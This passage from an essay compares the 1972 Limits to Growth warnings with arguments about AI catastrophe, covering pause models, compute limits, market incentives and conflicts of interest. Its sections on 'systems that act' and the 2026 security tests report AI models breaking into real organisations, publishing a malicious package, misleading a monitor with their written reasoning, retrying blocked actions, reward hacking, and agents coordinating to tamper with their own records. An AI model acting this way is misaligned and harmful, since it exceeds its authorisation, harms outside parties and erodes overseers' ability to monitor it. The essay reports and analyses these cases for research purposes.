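The term with $h$ represents the danger of having AI of a given ability in use, which accumulates each month. The term with $k$ represents the danger of moving to a stronger system that nobody yet understands. Knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 per cent of what it would have been.

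In this model, slowing down does not make each step up in capability less dangerous, and it adds months of exposure to the AI already in use. It can help only through what people learn in the extra time. A pause removes the danger of new steps while it lasts, but developers have to take the same steps afterwards.

At full speed, the climb from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The table below applies the hazard equation to a pause just before the climb begins. It holds computing power fixed during the pause and ignores the small risk from AI already in use. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is also 75 per cent in the less productive cases.

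| Length of pause | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 56% | 66% | 75% |
| 12 months | 39% | 56% | 75% |
| 24 months | 16% | 39% | 75% |

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) took the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reduce the risk to the 40 per cent in the same example. The benefit of a one-year pause therefore follows from Gan's choice of inputs and is not a finding. The table shows how much the case for a pause depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan points out nobody has measured.

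The timing of a pause is less sensitive to this one number. Progress accelerates so sharply that the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half takes 3. Gan assigns three quarters of the hazard to those last three months. A government that waited until the halfway mark and then needed six months to act would be too late. The exact split is an assumption, but any growth that speeds up this sharply would leave little time to act.

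Computing power also keeps growing during a pause. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, it doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One plan of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even with safety research less productive than in the baseline, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

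The same growth makes a pause harder for two rival countries to keep. A country that starts six months behind and secretly resumes work at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with its rival. If it resumes after two years, it needs less than six months, because it has far more computing power by then. As the pause goes on, the rival therefore has less time to detect cheating and respond, and must pay for closer inspection. In Gan's example, the agreement fails after 18.9 months because inspection becomes too expensive. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while joint safety research with proper checks extends it to 25.5 months at the original cost. All three periods are shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

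In the model, the agreement weakens over time because each country keeps adding computers. An agreement that also limited chips by stopping new data centres would not face this particular deadline. A one-sided pause, in which one country caps its own risk while its rival races ahead, can raise total risk because the rival may draw level when both have highly capable AI.

### The objection that these models repeat World3's faults

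Nordhaus's complaint about the lack of data behind World2 applies with more force to models of AI. The World3 team could at least compare its run with seventy years of data on population and industry, but no record exists of AI takeovers, or of laws that restrained superhuman systems, to check a model's constants against. Gan's model gives a date to a tenth of a month, but it depends on invented inspection costs and on estimates that another group of forecasters made by judgment.

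Some of the quantities have no units. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also write the problem as capability minus control, but they concede that the two have no common scale. Putting each on a scale from 0 to 1, as the AI Safety Camp team did throughout its main model, does not make them comparable, and the choice of scale affects how large the gap looks and how fast it seems to grow. The gap can also widen while safeguards remain adequate, or stay constant when they never were. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use the subtraction only as shorthand. They add that slow safeguards do not have to fail, since old restrictions may already cover a new system, and a developer can hold the system back until better ones are ready.

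When the model produced an outcome that the AI Safety Camp team found implausible, the team treated this as a sign of faulty logic and reconsidered the model's structure. The model's output will therefore tend to agree with what the team already believed. The team has not yet varied the constants systematically to see which results still hold.

The team replies that people who object to false precision misunderstand the model's purpose. It regards the diagram of causes as the main product and the graphs as a check on consistency. Making assumptions precise enough to calculate with left the team less confident, because doing so exposed questions it had skipped when writing in ordinary prose. Someone who disagrees with the result can look for the arrow or number that is wrong. Gan makes a similar defence, labelling each input as assumed, fitted or taken from elsewhere, and calling the whole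 a scenario rather than an estimate.

This is a good defence of the small capacity–limiter model, which readers can check with a page of algebra. Anyone who rejects the model's conclusion about delay has to argue that uncontrolled capacity grows more slowly, that governments can act sooner, or that they can impose a limit and keep it. The defence is much weaker for the 18.9 months, because halving one assumed cost adds more than a year to the figure and doubling that cost means the agreement could never have held.

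## Where resource forecasting and AI forecasting differ

A shortage of copper and a loss of control over machines are different kinds of problems, even if growth and delay play a part in both. The table lists eight differences and how each affects the credibility of warnings about AI relative to the warning in *The Limits to Growth*.

| Difference | The 1972 warning | AI catastrophe | Effect on the AI warnings |
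|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Reaching them causes the harm | Reaching them slows development | Less credible, if the limits bind in time |
| Correction | Scarcity raises prices | Outsiders bear most of the risk | More credible than the claims about minerals, similar to those about pollution |
| Shape of the harm | Decline over decades | Possibly sudden and permanent | Less credible, but worse if true |
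| Agency | Ore does nothing | Systems may work around controls | Less credible without evidence of such behaviour |
| Evidence | One planet, no experiments | Tests on real systems | More credible for the early steps |
| Units | Tons, hectares, exajoules | No agreed units | Less credible |
| Time | Decades | Years | No change, but an earlier test |
| Incentives | The authors sold no resources | Some who warn also build AI | Mixed |

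### Limits that cause harm and limits that prevent it

In World3's standard run, industry declines because it runs into a limit, whereas a laboratory that runs out of chips or electricity only stops getting better AI. The common remark that no exponential lasts for ever therefore supports the forecast in The Limits to Growth that growth would end badly, but counts against the view that AI will improve until nobody can control it. People who hold that view worry about a different limit, which is how capable a system humans can supervise, and nothing physical stops AI from passing it.

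The physical limits are close enough to matter. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only two and a half times a year. The leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, they reach 80 per cent after

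$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln (4/3)} \approx 4.8 \text{ years}.$$

From then on they can grow hardly any faster than the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output, and even if it only doubled every year, it would equal all of world output in about seven years. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because steady spending still adds chips, and chips keep improving.

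High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is already in short supply, and the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Four chip designers used about 90 per cent of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), so they can't get much more by outbidding other buyers and must wait for new factories. The agency also expects data centres to roughly double their use of electricity by 2030, to about 3 per cent of the world's demand. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites forecasts that training runs could use 125 times as much computing power by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. At the present rate, though, a 125-fold increase takes only three years, so the trend may not last until 2030 even if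 these forecasts are right.

Better software might make up for missing hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on a number $r$, which can be read as how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers. If their number grows in proportion, each doubling of the total research multiplies the workforce by $2^r$, and the next doubling takes

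$$\frac{2}{2^r} = 2^{1-r}$$

times as long as the last. With $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, and progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With 1.2 each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and with 1.9 it takes 46 per cent less. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way.

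Other constraints may well hinder the acceleration. They acknowledge that it probably couldn't happen if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, and that nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether this is so. They also expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to sustain today's pace after 2028. Developers already work around this shortage in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's attempts, but biology may still require slow real-world experiments.

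Limits on chips, power and data weaken any forecast that AI will escape control by a particular year. They would prevent a catastrophe only if they stopped progress before AI became dangerous, and nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI would need.

### Who pays for a mistake

High prices averted much of the mineral scarcity that The Limits to Growth warned about in 1972, because anyone who found more copper or a substitute for it could make money. The same incentive now encourages people to remove the limits that might slow AI. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which rewards anyone who can supply more. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Someone who trusts markets to overcome scarcity should expect them to overcome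 a scarcity of chips too.

No price rises as the risk of losing control of AI grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model a month early, but doing so adds a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1,000 trillion, about a decade of world output. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of what it gains. The numbers are invented, but any company whose mistakes could cost far more than it owns faces a similar choice.

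Customers punish some faults, such as a model deleting their files, so companies have good reason to fix those. But pressure to please customers can also lead a company to drop training against other faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. The company trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of breaking the rules to finish it. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, within the normal variation, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls dropping the exercises a mistake.

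Competition makes such choices harder to avoid. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn of a possible "race to the bottom on safety" and want the industry to agree on common standards. In this respect, AI is more like a pollutant such as lead in petrol than a scarce mineral such as copper. Economists who dismissed the report's fears about minerals conceded that markets alone would not deal with pollution, and for the same reason they should not expect markets alone to keep AI under control.

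### A sudden and permanent loss

World3's collapse takes decades, and billions of people live through it, whereas a loss of control over AI might be quick and irreversible. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse 209 conclusions about existential risk expressed by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could repair a serious failure. Yampolskiy argues that people could not recover from an existential failure the way a company can recover from a security breach.

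If he is right, it makes sense to take precautions even when the probability is low. But a harm worse than a collapse is usually also less likely, because more has to go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are widely scattered and that some could adapt even after a global disaster. Anyone who argues that extinction will follow therefore has to explain why every attempt to intervene, adapt and recover would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route as a chain of seven stages, from a hazardous AI process to an existential outcome, with six transitions between them. If each transition has an 80 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a 26 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the chance falls to about 1.6 per cent.

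Multiplying probabilities in this way can also understate the risk. A system that has already defeated one safeguard is probably good at defeating safeguards, so its chances of defeating the later ones may be high. There may also be several routes to the same end. In one slow route, people could hand over one decision after another, without any single disaster, until they had no realistic way to take them back.

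### Systems that act

A copper deposit does not react to geologists' attempts to find it, but an AI system may act against its developers. Shah and colleagues argue that when a system does harm by mistake, ordinary engineering methods such as testing and staged release work well because nothing opposes the engineers. When a system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, they recommend treating it like an employee who might be a spy, with restricted access and constant monitoring.

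An AI model can mislead its monitors through the arguments it produces. Anthropic gave one of its automated monitors the record of a real break-in by Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning, which described the surroundings as a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, but its mistaken account still misled the monitor.

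Hattiangadi and colleagues think it misleading to say that such models disobey, since the models have no intentions. They call the behaviour *reward hacking*, which means doing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and note that even robot vacuum cleaners do it. They may be right about intentions, but the behaviour is dangerous either way, because a system that keeps trying whatever completes its task will also try ways round a barrier. When Anthropic replayed parts of the break-in with another safeguard switched on, Mythos 5 often responded to a blocked action by trying a similar one.

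Resource depletion requires only that people keep extracting resources, while an AI takeover also requires systems that pursue aims against people's wishes for long enough to win. Without evidence of such behaviour, this additional assumption of agency would make the AI warnings less credible than the 1972 warning in The Limits to Growth.

### What the 2026 security tests show

The World3 team could not run controlled experiments on the planet, whereas AI developers can run the same system hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. In 2026, AI developers also had serious incidents to investigate.

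In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercise wrongly, so it did have access. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

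In July Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it withdrew this explanation because experiments did not support it. Researchers edited the evidence shown to the model in the record of the Mythos 5 incident and let it continue from there. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the research model from earlier points, it usually carried on with the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

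Researchers can also run controlled experiments to test whether a kind of training causes a kind of harm in AI models, and nobody can do the equivalent for the world economy. In a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the company. A ninth, which Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, did so in 38 per cent of runs.

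In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The improvement is encouraging, but the rates are a poor guide to behaviour in the real world, because in every harmful run the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

The incidents don't show a model trying to take over. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no cooperation between models. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was more worrying on oversight and cooperation. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own records. A wrongly configured test doesn't explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our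 alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. In all of these tests, however, people had asked the models to attack something, and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards that protect its released products.

The 2026 incidents are good evidence for the early steps of the argument. Trained systems sometimes cross boundaries to finish a task, and pre-release tests did not reveal how far these systems would go. The incidents are only weak evidence for the later steps, in which a system gains lasting power that people cannot take back. Anthropic thinks that present methods can probably correct these faults, but that nobody yet knows how to make far more powerful systems reliably safe.

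The warning about AI still has stronger evidence than the 1972 warning, because no one has found the surge in mining's share of the world's machinery that would support the standard run.

### Quantities without units

Turner's highest and lowest estimates of the world's original supply of fossil fuel differ by a factor of two and a half, but both are measured in exajoules, a standard unit of energy. AI capability has no comparable unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is not even a widely accepted way to classify capabilities, and that systems can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

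The choice of scale even determines whether progress looks exponential. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen linearly since late 2024, by 14 points a year. If both trends hold, each doubling of the time horizon adds about four points to the index. Both measures are valid, but the same models improve exponentially on one and linearly on the other. Computing power has a unit and grows exponentially. Recht says people who predict doom claim that machine intelligence does too, but that claim has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for intelligence.

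Alignment, the degree to which a system does what its developers intend, is harder still. Anthropic had another AI model score biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more safety training averaged about 2.8. Nobody knows what score would be good enough for a system that surpasses people at everything. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

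*The Limits to Growth* could at least estimate how many years a known supply of a resource would last. Warnings about AI are weaker in this respect because they lack a comparable estimate, and reassuring forecasts about AI have the same weakness.

### Years instead of decades

People will learn whether the warnings about AI are right much sooner than they can judge those in *The Limits to Growth*, which puts the end of growth no later than about 2072. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, and Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030.

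The reliability of an extrapolation depends on how much the quantity grows as well as on how many years pass, so a forecast for 2028 is not necessarily safer than one for 2072. An economy growing by 4 per cent a year doubles about two and a half times in the 45 years between 1970 and 2015, when output per person peaks in the standard run. At the present rate, the computing power used to train leading models doubles almost seven times in three years. By that measure, a three-year forecast about AI goes further beyond past experience than the standard run did. The short dates don't make the AI warnings more likely to be true, but they make it harder for people to go on believing a failed forecast for decades.

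### People who warn about what they build

Meadows and colleagues did not sell the resources they studied, whereas many of the people who warn about AI work for companies that sell it. Chan and colleagues include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary.

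Critics suspect that such warnings are good for business. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of proposing safety rules that would cripple competitors who give their models away, and compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers. Amodei has replied, in a post that Fortune quoted in August, that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading companies. Looking at which companies each rule would burden would settle this. A costly test that applied only to the largest developers would mostly affect Anthropic and its closest rivals, while a ban on free models would mostly affect other developers.

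A warning about one's own product can also harm the company that gives it, which normally makes the warning more believable. If a tobacco company had announced in 1950 that cigarettes cause cancer, few people would have called it a sales trick. AI is a less clear case, because a company that says its product may soon be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the product is powerful. The companies have an equally obvious reason to play down dangers that might lead to lawsuits or strict laws. Anthropic's assessment of its own models is open to suspicion for that reason, although the company has published the record of the worst incident and given METR broad access for an independent investigation.

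These motives are a reason to discount company claims that outsiders cannot check. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who do not work for AI companies, also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues.

Unlike the 1972 team, AI builders can also help make their own forecasts of capability come true, as Recht's phrase "design documents" implies, or prevent that by slowing down.

### What the two cases share

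Both warnings start from exponential growth driven by investment. In World3, factories produce the output used to build more factories. In AI, current and expected revenue fund the purchase of more chips. Recht observes that exponential progress in engineering first requires exponential growth in resources. According to the IEA, companies can no longer pay for all their data centres themselves. Growth in AI therefore now also depends on investor confidence, and it could end in a financial slump long before it reaches a physical limit or anyone loses control of AI.

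Both also involve late feedback. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that governments would have to deal with fast-compounding risks through a "slow and rickety policy apparatus". Even a company that is looking for problems can take months to find them. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August 2026, about seven months after it happened in January. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can complete doubles almost twice in that time.

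The oldest dispute about the report, whether human ingenuity can keep pace with growth, has carried over to AI. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technical breakthrough in history, and he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Solow and Nordhaus had similar confidence in technology, and the record so far supports them on minerals. With AI, however, ingenuity can strengthen the threat as well as the defence. Chan and colleagues think the defence might keep up in computer security, where both sides can work at the speed of software, but they are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, then inject it one patient at a time.
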